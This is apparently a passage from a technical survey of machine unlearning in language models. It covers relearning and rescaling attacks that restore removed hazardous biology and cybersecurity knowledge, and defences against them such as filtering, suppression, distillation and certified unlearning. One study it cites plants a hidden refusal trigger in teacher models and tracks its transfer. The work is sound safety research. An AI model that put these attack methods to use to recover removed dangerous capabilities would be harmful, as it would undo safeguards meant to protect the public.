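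More informative experiments test which parts of the network produce the forgetting. Each layer of a language model contains an attention component, which gathers information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward block, which interpretability researchers often describe as a memory. The first part of the block computes coefficients from the current text, and the second part holds a fixed list of value vectors. The block outputs the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. Under the memory interpretation, the value vectors store facts and the coefficients determine which facts the model retrieves.

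Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used this account to look for the effect of unlearning. They made two seven-billion-weight models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, unlearn ten well-known concepts each, with gradient difference and with a preference-training method related to NPO. Then they put one kind of component back to its original state, five consecutive layers at a time, and calculated

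knowledge recovery score = 1 − (error after restoration) / (error before restoration)

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's output scores over the next 30 tokens of answers to ten questions about each concept. A score of 1 means the restored model gives the original outputs, and 0 means restoration achieved nothing.

Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001 at every location tested. Restoring attention gave scores above 0.3 from the middle layers onwards and above 0.4 in the deeper ones. Restoring the coefficients of just the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or more, and restoring attention and coefficients together raised it to a peak above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods leave the stored facts intact and change how the model retrieves them.

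The scores for attention and coefficients are weaker evidence of this than they look. Value vectors are weights, but coefficients and attention outputs are activations, which the original model computes from the question using the knowledge it still has. By the data-processing argument, the information that reappears may therefore have come from the restored activations rather than the unlearned weights. This is especially likely in the last layers, where so little computation remains that the original coefficients almost determine the output. A useful control would put the same activations into a copy of the model saved before it learned the concept. If that copy also scored 0.8, the score would not show what the unlearned weights contain.

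The near-zero scores for the value vectors are more informative because they show that changes to these weights did not cause the forgetting. Whether the facts survived then depends on whether the model stores them in those vectors.

### Neurons that suppress the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, compare what each neuron contributes to an answer before and after unlearning, without bringing in activations from another model. Their measure is

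attribution = (the neuron's activation) × (slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation)

A neuron's attribution estimates how much the probability of the answer would fall if the neuron's activation were set to zero. A neuron with a positive attribution supports the answer, and one with a negative attribution works against it. The positive attributions should shrink if unlearning erased the knowledge, but they could stay while new negative ones appeared if it only hid the knowledge.

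In a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, most of the unlearning methods that Yang and colleagues tried increased the negative influence more than they reduced the positive influence. The researchers call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" and found them mainly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier words the model attends to.

However, a fall in positive attribution would not establish erasure, because suppression can also cause it. A neuron's attribution depends on the slope of the answer's probability, which equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. If unlearning cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.009, the attribution falls to a hundredth of its earlier value even when the neuron's activation and the slope of the logarithm stay the same. Growth in negative influence is sounder evidence, because a falling probability would tend to shrink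 negative influence too.

Their method, Ssiuu, adds a penalty to the unlearning method gradient difference. At each training step, it calculates an attribution for every weight and penalises any change in the negative attributions since the previous step. The model then has to forget mainly by weakening what supports the answer. They tested Ssiuu on FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about celebrities, with 5% of the questions as the forget set. In one attack, they fine-tuned the model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. In another, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies. The table gives the highest accuracy during each attack, averaged over three runs.

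| Model | Method | After 10% of forgotten questions | After 30% | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 | NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 | Ssiuu | 15% | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Gradient difference | 28% | 43% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 | NPO | 23% | 48% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Ssiuu | 5% | 29% | 13% |

Ssiuu does best in every column, but this doesn't show that it removed the knowledge. Yang and colleagues tested only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every model starts at zero. Each question has three options, so a model without the knowledge would stay at zero if the attack left its answers unchanged and would reach about 33% if the attack made it guess again. All six Ssiuu scores fall within this range, as do five of the six for NPO. These scores are compatible with removal, but they could equally mean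 that the attack barely changed the model's wrong answers.

Other measurements fit the second explanation too. The Ssiuu model's attributions before and after the attack had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.73 for gradient ascent. This shows that the model was stable, which it could be with or without the knowledge. The test was also small. It used about 33 questions (five per cent of 664), so a single answer changes the score in one run by at least three points.

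Some other results clearly show hidden knowledge. After gradient ascent on Qwen, fine-tuning on Alpaca brought accuracy to 64%, almost twice chance, although that data was unrelated to the forgotten facts. Yang and colleagues also passed activations from the Llama model's intermediate layers through its output layer and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong one. After gradient difference, the right answer was the more probable of the two only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, so picking the less probable answer would have been right about 80% of the time. After Ssiuu, the figure was close to 50%, so this method no longer revealed the right answer, though another might.

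Ssiuu resisted retraining less well on TOFU, where the score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the right answer. After training on 30% of the forgotten questions, the overlap rose from 18% to 38% for Ssiuu and from 19% to 52% for gradient difference. Part of each rise may reflect the style of the answers rather than their facts.

### Directions that unlearning leaves unchanged

A layer's activations can also retain the original information in directions that unlearning barely changes. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for these directions with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. In a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights, the first few directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations on the forget set, and each of the remaining directions,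 called minor components, accounted for little.

The experiments measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each direction and what fraction of that movement a relearning attack reversed. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed little during unlearning, and those changes were harder to reverse. The other unlearning losses showed the same pattern.

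Xiao and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which small weight changes have linear effects. If the activations have variance σ² along some direction, the fraction recovered after t steps is approximately

1 − e^(−cσ²t)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose the attacker recovers 90% of the change along a dominant direction in 10 steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, 10 steps recover only 2.3%, and reaching 90% takes 1,000. By this formula, putting the forgetting into minor components delays recovery but does not prevent it. They add a separate argument that the attacker's gradients along these directions differ from one example to the next and largely cancel out, so that even long training might not restore them.

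Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation and the dominant components before calculating the forget loss, so that the changes fall in the remaining directions. They combined it with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking trains the outputs of the feed-forward blocks to be perpendicular to their original values, and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) removes common directions from the gradient before each update. The table shows accuracy on the held-out-fact test before and after RTT.

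| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 58% | 64% | 68% |
| MLP Breaking | 27%, then 56% | 30%, then 59% | 27%, then 52% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20%, then 37% | 22%, then 30% | 33%, then 39% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 26%, then 32% | 23%, then 26% | 26%, then 31% |

With both additions, the model scored only 26% on biology after the attack, practically the level of guessing, while its MMLU score had fallen by less than a point. This is a much better result for knowledge from pretraining than any that Deeb and Roger found. CIR seems to account for most of it, since adding MCU to plain RMU without CIR lowered cybersecurity accuracy after the attack only from 55% to 54%.

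Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the choice of directions mattered by subtracting 32 random directions, or 32 from further down the list, instead of the dominant ones. Accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack was then 37% or 38%, about the same as with CIR alone. How they did the subtraction also mattered. When they did not treat the average activation as a separate direction, accuracy on biology after the attack rose to 35%, worse than without MCU.

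The biology result could mean that the minor components held the information specific to each fact and that changing them destroyed it. It could also mean that the facts are still there and RTT was too short or too poorly targeted to recover them, which the formula allows. Accuracy near chance is consistent with both explanations. Accuracy on Part A of the layered model was also close to chance under one attack before another attack raised it to 51%.

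Xiao and colleagues also added SAM to the unlearning methods. In some settings it slightly reduced the accuracy that RTT restored, but the gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability. On their account, SAM still changes the model mainly along the dominant components, where relearning easily reverses the change. That would help explain how SAM could slow the return of hazardous biology knowledge in the short attacks by Fan and colleagues yet do little to stop held-out facts from coming back.

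## Comparisons with models that never learned the material

A relearning attack also teaches the model the subject, so its speed means little without a baseline, which is the same attack run on a model that never learned the material. The baseline is needed even when the attacker's data excludes the forget set. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that even the retain set can teach the baseline model something about the forget set if the two overlap.

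An unlearned model that relearns the material much faster than a model never trained on it has probably retained some of it. Slower relearning is harder to interpret. Rosati and colleagues compared a small BERT classifier that had unlearned two categories of news with a baseline, the same pretrained BERT without any training on those categories. The baseline learned the categories in about 75 steps, while the unlearned classifier needed 252 on average. Judged by speed alone, the unlearned classifier would seem to contain less knowledge of the categories than the baseline. Yet the rescaled version of the unlearned classifier needed only 25 steps, fewer than the baseline.

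The baseline was also a poor match on the categories that the unlearned classifier was supposed to keep. Its accuracy on them was only 34%, compared with 96% for the unlearned classifier. Ideally, the two models would differ only in the target knowledge, and the surest way to achieve that is to train both from scratch.

### Copying a teacher that never learned the target

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained two language models of 100 million weights each, one on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same output probabilities as the oracle on both English and Korean text, until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a third model of the same size, with random starting weights, to copy the oracle in the same way.

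On such text, the two students now behaved like a model that had never seen Korean, so by any test of outputs they had forgotten it perfectly. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned at about the oracle's pace. The pattern was the same at every learning rate and in a second experiment, in which the models were to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

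Because the students had copied the same teacher, the difference must come from their starting weights. An unlearning objective that scores only the outputs can therefore reach its best possible value and still leave the model able to relearn the material faster. This is a stronger result than the failure of any particular method, because developers normally have no oracle and must use a rough substitute such as gradient ascent.

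It is less certain that the head start is retained knowledge of Korean. The bilingual model was trained on twice as much text as the oracle, which may have made it quicker to learn any new language. A third student, trained first on English and Finnish and then trained to copy the oracle, would show how much of the head start was general. The held-out-fact test can't settle this because Korean is a skill rather than a set of facts.

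In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), unlearned classifiers came close to a retrained model in accuracy, but their internal representations all resembled the original model's more than the retrained one's. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore recommends comparing an unlearned model's representations, as well as its outputs, with those of a retrained model. However, resemblance to the original is only weak evidence that knowledge survived, because unlearning starts from the original weights and may leave much of the network nearly unchanged.

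### Unlearning, then noise, then distillation

Lee and colleagues use distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs, to make unlearning harder to undo. They apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a student model with random starting weights on the unlearned model's outputs. The students relearned the removed material much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

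The quality of the teacher affected how much resistance the student gained. On arithmetic, a method that makes the outputs on forgotten problems as even as possible left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the retained skills and 1.3% on the forgotten ones. The RMU teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student gained less resistance.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. Its student starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

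θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of fresh random weights, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. The student starts as the unlearned model at α = 0 and keeps none of that model's weights at α = 1. Distillation then continues until the student regains 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger α made the student more resistant but required more distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

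The noise may erase less than its name suggests. For their main comparison with other methods, Lee and colleagues used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, so the student started with 0.4 times the old weights plus 0.06 times the random ones. If trained and random weights are about equally large, the old weights outweigh the noise by nearly seven to one. In their tests on WMDP, they used α = 0.25 and no noise, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and can be reversed by dividing. At that setting, only the distillation that follows can destroy information. Lee and colleagues measured how fast the resulting model relearns, not how much of the old information is still in the weights.

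UNDO resisted 500 steps of relearning Korean and arithmetic better than SAM and RepNoise did. Its WMDP results, from a Gemma model with two billion weights, were more modest. UNDO slowed relearning for both unlearning methods tested, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

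A student that starts from random weights can still inherit knowledge through its teacher's outputs. If the teacher's probabilities reveal the World Health Organization's founding year by making 1948 far less likely than neighbouring years, a student that copies them faithfully will reveal it too. Distillation can remove knowledge that doesn't appear in the teacher's outputs, so it depends on an unlearning method that leaves no such pattern in them.

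The pattern can also appear in text unrelated to the subject. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned teachers on benchmark questions and trained students on the teachers' outputs for unrelated material. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose for every student, including those that had seen only sequences of numbers. The paper also gave some teachers a hidden trigger that made them refuse requests. Students seldom acquired the trigger from the teacher's text, but did so much more readily from its output probabilities, which UNDO's students copy.

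### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer who trains a model from scratch can try to keep the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. They used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. Their strong filter deleted every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and returned the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from that phase to about 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute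 needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense, but much worse on the WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that pushes activations on harmful text towards a right angle with their original direction. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over such defences.

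Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles gave better evidence of what the weights contained. The articles had nothing to do with biological threats, yet circuit breaking soon stopped working and the biology scores rose. The articles could hardly have taught the model the answers, so it must have had much of the knowledge already. The filtered models' scores did not change, as one would expect of models that had never learned the material.

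O'Brien and colleagues also found that WMDP scores can mislead in either kind of test. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore removed the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a test in which the model rates each answer separately. Even so, scores often went up when they trained filtered models on deliberately falsified biology. They suspect that biology-themed text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, a model can improve its score without learning any correct facts.

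Filtering's advantage over unlearning varies with the study and the filtering method. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures how much medical text an attacker needs to make a model of 1.8 billion weights match an unfiltered one. A model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU, far below the factor of ten in *Deep Ignorance*. A model trained on text with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many as the RMU model. RMU also fell further behind as the models grew.

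In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. O'Brien and colleagues claim less in the paper, where they write that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. The 305 million tokens used in the further training are about 0.06% of the pretraining total. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than more training steps, since WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, but they have not measured how much that would slow an attacker.

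A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Filtering had removed facts about biological threats, but the models could still read a scientific text and reason about it. Adding circuit breaking blocked this when the researchers only supplied the abstracts, but no combination of defences they tried held up when they also fine-tuned the model.

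### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

If a model trained on filtered data lacks the filtered knowledge but can easily be taught it, a developer might try to make that knowledge harder to teach while the model is still learning everything else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests running tamper-resistance methods for longer, or during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tested a simple form of this in *DETER*. They trained models with 113 million to about one billion weights, with medicine as the subject to suppress and biology as the closest subject to keep.

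They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens in the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%. To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a medical database, and counted the tokens it needed before it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did. They chose the attacker's learning rate separately for each model. The table gives the averages in millions of tokens.

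| Weights in the model | Filtered documents | Filtered tokens | Filtered documents, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the attacker's token count by about 20 compared with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. The damage to other abilities was fairly small. Relative to the unfiltered model, the loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59 with suppression and by 0.44 with filtering alone. On general questions, it rose by 0.16 and 0.03, respectively. In the smallest model, the biology loss rose more, by 1.01 with suppression and 0.49 with filtering alone.

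Even the largest of these amounts, 2.09 million tokens, is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text. The filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and it can hardly have learned medicine from that. More likely it adjusted to the style of PubMed articles and drew on medicine that the filter had missed. Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on medical questions and continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining. By then the suppressed model still did worse on these questions than the filtered one, but it had lost its advantage over token filtering.

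A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows that a model's apparent ignorance before an attack may be a poor guide to its resistance. They normally kept separate running averages of the gradients for pretraining and suppression. When the smallest model used shared averages, its medical loss before fine-tuning was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, instead of 0.47. Nearly all of that extra loss vanished within the first few steps of the attack. The attack needed 1.62 times as many tokens as it did against filtering alone, almost the same as the 1.66 times with separate averages.

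Suppression may also leave more information in the weights than filtering does. A gradient-ascent step on a medical sentence uses that sentence, so the final weights depend on it. Training a model to avoid the correct dose of a drug could make that dose as easy to identify from the weights as training the model to give it. The filtered model was never trained on the removed documents, so the case that it lacks the knowledge is stronger, even though it is easier to teach. Glarou and Jaggi did not test how much medical knowledge remained in their models and list the question for future work.

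### The filtered model after rescaling

Rosati and colleagues argue that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* may have little to do with missing knowledge. They took two of the released 6.9-billion-parameter models, one trained on data that had passed the strong filter and one trained on unfiltered data, and fine-tuned them on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. They repeated this after rescaling each model without changing its outputs. Each figure comes from three runs.

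| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on 100 held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rescaled filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. The last row is stronger evidence against the usual interpretation of such tests. That model was trained on all the biology in the training data and gave the same outputs as before, yet it took longer to reach 60% than the filtered model did. A tester who compared only those two would have wrongly concluded that the model trained on the biology was the one that lacked the knowledge.

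The results are weaker evidence about whether filtering works. Accuracy on the training questions shows how well a model fits answers it has been given, which a model that knows no biology can memorise. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. With 100 questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points, and the three runs don't reduce this error because they all used the same questions, so the gap could be real or due to chance.

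The held-out scores don't isolate knowledge either. The attack used the whole set of biology questions, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had excluded because models could guess the answers. The filtered model's 45.3% is about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer. Deeb and Roger also found that some of the questions closely resemble one another. The rise from 45.3% to 54.0% may therefore come from shortcuts and near-duplicate questions as well as knowledge of biology.

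Rosati and colleagues also did not treat the two models equally. They made the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one learn slower, but they do not report rescaling the unfiltered model to learn faster. An attacker could try that too, and by the researchers' own argument the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model. If rescaling also sped up the unfiltered model, filtering might keep its advantage.

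That advantage was already small in this attack. Rosati and colleagues checked accuracy every 25 steps, and the original models' medians differ by one check. O'Brien and colleagues had trained on scientific documents for more than 30 times as many steps, and nobody has yet shown what rescaling would do over a run that long. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, but they also write that safety pretraining "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for rescaling.

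Their experiment does not touch the Wikipedia result, because rescaling adds no biology to a model that lacks it.

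## Certified unlearning and equivalence to retraining

Experiments can compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the material, but only on the tests that researchers choose to run. Certified unlearning covers every test, because it includes a proof that the unlearned model is statistically close to one built without the forget set. The proof also applies to fine-tuning attacks of any length. However, the developer has to add noise to the weights, and the guarantee concerns the influence of particular documents, which may differ from knowledge of a subject.

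### What the certificate guarantees

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, call an algorithm (ε, δ)-unlearning if some reference algorithm that uses only the retained data satisfies, for every dataset, every forget set and every set O of possible weights,

Pr[unlearned weights lie in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference weights lie in O] + δ

and if the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. The definition comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a calculation.

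Koloskova and colleagues mostly use as their reference a model retrained without the forget set and then processed with the same unlearning algorithm, rather than an ordinary retrained model. If that algorithm adds noise, the reference is noisy too, so the certificate doesn't guarantee a useful model. For example, an algorithm that ignored its inputs and always returned random weights would satisfy the definition with ε = δ = 0.

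The main strength of the definition is that it survives any later processing. Suppose an attacker downloads the weights, rescales them, fine-tunes them on chosen data and counts it as a success if the model then passes some test. Let O be the set of all weights from which this attack succeeds. Nobody needs to know what O looks like, because the inequality holds for every set:

Pr[attack succeeds on the unlearned model] ≤ e^ε × Pr[attack succeeds on the reference] + δ

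If the attack uses random numbers, the inequality holds for each draw of those numbers and therefore on average. It holds however far the attack moves the weights and however many steps it takes, and any rescaling counts as part of the attack. It assumes that the attacker would use the same data on either model and sees only the unlearned weights, so it does not cover someone who kept a copy of the original model.

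For example, suppose an attack succeeds on the reference 10% of the time and δ is negligible. With ε = 1, it succeeds on the unlearned model at most 27% of the time. With ε = 3, the formula gives 201%, which sets no limit. The exchanged inequality gives a slightly better result. The reference resists the attack 90% of the time, so the unlearned model must resist it at least 90%/e³, or 4.5%, of the time. The attack can therefore succeed at most 95.5% of the time, a limit that is of little use to a developer.

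Because the definition works in both directions, it also limits how far the unlearned model can resist learning the target. A certified model is about as easy to teach as its reference model, which may learn the target quickly despite having no information about it. If an attack succeeds on the reference model 95% of the time, then with ε = 1 it fails on the unlearned model at most 13.6% of the time.

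A certificate also limits what anyone can read from the weights, though less strictly than zero mutual information does. Consider two possible worlds, one where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 and one where it was founded in 1949. If the forget set includes every document that gives the year, the reference is the same in both worlds. For any method of guessing the year, the probabilities that the reference leads to 1948 and to 1949 add up to one. In each world, the unlearned model must lead to the wrong answer at least e^(−ε) times as often as the reference does. If the worlds are equally likely, the guess is therefore wrong at least e^(−ε)/2 of the time. This means nobody can be right more than about 55% of the time when ε = 0.1, or about 82% when ε = 1.

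### Approaching the retrained optimum and adding noise

The usual way to obtain a certificate is to move the weights close to those that retraining would have produced, then add enough noise to hide the remaining difference. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, prove such a guarantee for linear models such as logistic regression. They start from the weights that minimise the loss on all the data, then reduce the loss on the retained data with Newton steps, which use curvature as well as slope. They stop within a set distance of the exact minimum and add normally distributed noise.

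If the same procedure starts at the retrained minimum, the Newton steps leave the weights where they are, because the slope there is already zero. The reference is therefore the retrained minimum plus noise. The unlearned model and the reference come from two identical clouds of noise whose centres are at most s apart, and if the clouds are wide compared with s, an observer can hardly tell which one a model came from. The theorem sets the scale of the noise at

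σ = (s/ε) × 2√(2 ln(2/δ))

and shows that the expected distance between the released weights and the retrained minimum is at most

√(s² + σ²d)

where d is the number of weights. With s = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 0.1. The expected displacement is then at most about 3 for a model with 1,000 weights and about 8,300 for one with seven billion.

These figures only illustrate how the displacement grows. The theorem requires ε to be strictly below 1, so the example is a limiting case, and the formula gives an upper bound. The figures are ordinary lengths only if the matrix that defines distance in the theorem is the identity. The second-order method builds this matrix from the retained data and adds less noise in directions that those data determine precisely, so the same displacement may do less damage. More seriously, the convergence proof requires a convex loss, which language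 models do not have.

The example also favours the large model. It adds the same noise to each weight at both sizes, so the total grows only because there are more weights. But a seven-billion-weight model would need an average error of about 0.0000001 per weight to come within 0.01 of the retrained minimum. If the error per weight stayed the same as in the small model, s would also grow, and the displacement would reach about 22 million.

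### Certificates for neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues avoid the need to find a minimum. They first shorten the weight vector, if necessary, to a maximum length C₀, so that the original and retrained models start at most 2C₀ apart. They then fine-tune on the retained data with the update

new weights = (1 − γλ) × old weights − γ × clipped gradient + noise

where γ is the learning rate and λ controls how fast the old weights shrink. Clipping limits the gradient to a length C₁, so no step can push the two models apart by more than 2γC₁, whatever the shape of the loss. The noise gradually hides the difference between them. Once the procedure reaches the chosen ε and δ, the developer can continue with ordinary fine-tuning, because the certificate survives any later processing that uses only the retained data.

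They tested this on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random 10% of the training images with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The larger classifier reached 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. They also trained a small three-layer network on top of a frozen ResNet-18, a standard image model pretrained on public data. This network reached 60% accuracy on a harder set of 100 classes after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Their certificate covers the whole model because the frozen part was never trained on the forget set, but it doesn't guarantee the removal of anything the frozen part learned from public data. The same limit would apply if a developer certified only a new layer on a pretrained language model.

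These savings probably do not come from what the original model had learned. In one run reported by Koloskova and colleagues, γ is 0.01 and λ is 50, so each step halves the old weights. After 30 steps, their direct contribution has shrunk by a factor of about a billion. The clipped gradients can add at most 0.2 to the length of the weight vector, while the noise from a single step adds about 35. Accuracy fell almost to zero and then overtook retraining within about one pass. Koloskova and colleagues take this recovery as a sign that useful information survived, but by these figures the procedure came close to restarting from random weights.

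Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a more general reason for doubt. A worst-case certificate makes the result nearly independent of the starting weights, which could be random. If ε = 1 and the procedure fails to produce a good model from the trained weights 10% of the time, it would fail from random weights at most about 27% of the time in the same number of steps. Starting from random weights is a way to retrain, so such a procedure can't reliably produce a good model much faster than the best retraining method.

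Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst-case starting distance with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. The estimate comes from ten pairs of training runs, each pair using the same random choices with and without the deleted data. This allows less noise but makes the certificate depend on the estimate. If a quarter of all such pairs were further apart than the chosen distance, ten pairs would still all fall within it about 6% of the time, so the test is a weak basis for a guarantee with δ = 0.00001. They acknowledge that the certificate is conditional and show how to recalculate ε for a finished run if the estimate proves too low.

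Their second change is to divide the weight space into perpendicular blocks and add noise to one block at a time. The noise on each weight is no smaller, but the model can adjust through training before the next block changes. The older method had cut the accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small image model, from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of further training did not restore it. With blocks, accuracy fell less and recovered better. In a test that deleted one whole class of photographs, the block method reached 83.4% accuracy on the test images in under a minute, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes.

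The networks in these tests had at most about 11 million weights, several hundred times fewer than a seven-billion-weight language model. Koloskova and colleagues expect the method to become harder to use as the number of weights grows. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that guarantees from differential privacy weaken at the size of language models, and that researchers have not yet validated the formal tools at that scale.

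### Training in stages and methods that see only the forget set

Certified methods generally use the retained data, but reprocessing even a small part of a language model's training data takes a lot of compute. Some popular methods therefore use only gradients computed on the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a method cannot always match retraining if the model was trained in stages and the method ignores the order of the stages.

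Suppose a model has a single weight θ, the forget loss is (θ − y)², and the developer unlearns by gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05. Each step multiplies the distance between θ and y by 1.1. Two models that learned the same data in different orders will usually start unlearning from slightly different values of θ, and the gap between them also grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as large. Yu and colleagues prove that in linear regression with more weights than training examples, the predictions of two such models also move apart exponentially, so at some point at least one of the models must be far from the retrained reference. Giving each training order its own reference would not help in the long run, because the distance between two fixed references does not grow.

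The proof covers only gradient ascent that runs for long enough, and a developer would normally stop early. Yu and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets in different orders. They then unlearned the dataset that had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. In the smallest Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 7.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 0.18 if it had learned them last. With NPO, the figures were 1.9 and 0.05. The effect of unlearning on the models' accuracy in school maths also varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order.

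A method can avoid this result by using retained data or accounting for the training history, and Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude certified procedures. But training in stages also complicates certification. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the certified definition to models that learn a series of tasks and requires the guarantee to hold after every stage. It finds a trade-off between remembering earlier tasks and deleting data efficiently.

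Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, identify a different obstacle, which exists even without stages. They consider an algorithm that receives only the trained model and the forget set. For example, suppose a learner takes labelled points on a line and keeps only the leftmost positive one. It returns 3 whether the positive points are 3 and 5 or 3 and 50. If the point 3 must be forgotten, retraining would give 5 in the first case and 50 in the second. The unlearning algorithm receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't determine which answer is right.

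More possible datasets make the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 datasets lead to the same trained model but to 1,000 well-separated retrained models, and that each reference lands near its own retrained model 90% of the time. The unlearning algorithm has the same output distribution for all of them. To satisfy the certificate with δ = 0, this distribution must put a probability of at least 0.9e^(−ε) near each of the 1,000 retrained models. These probabilities can't add up to more than one, so ε must be at least ln(900), or about 6.8, which is too large to be useful.

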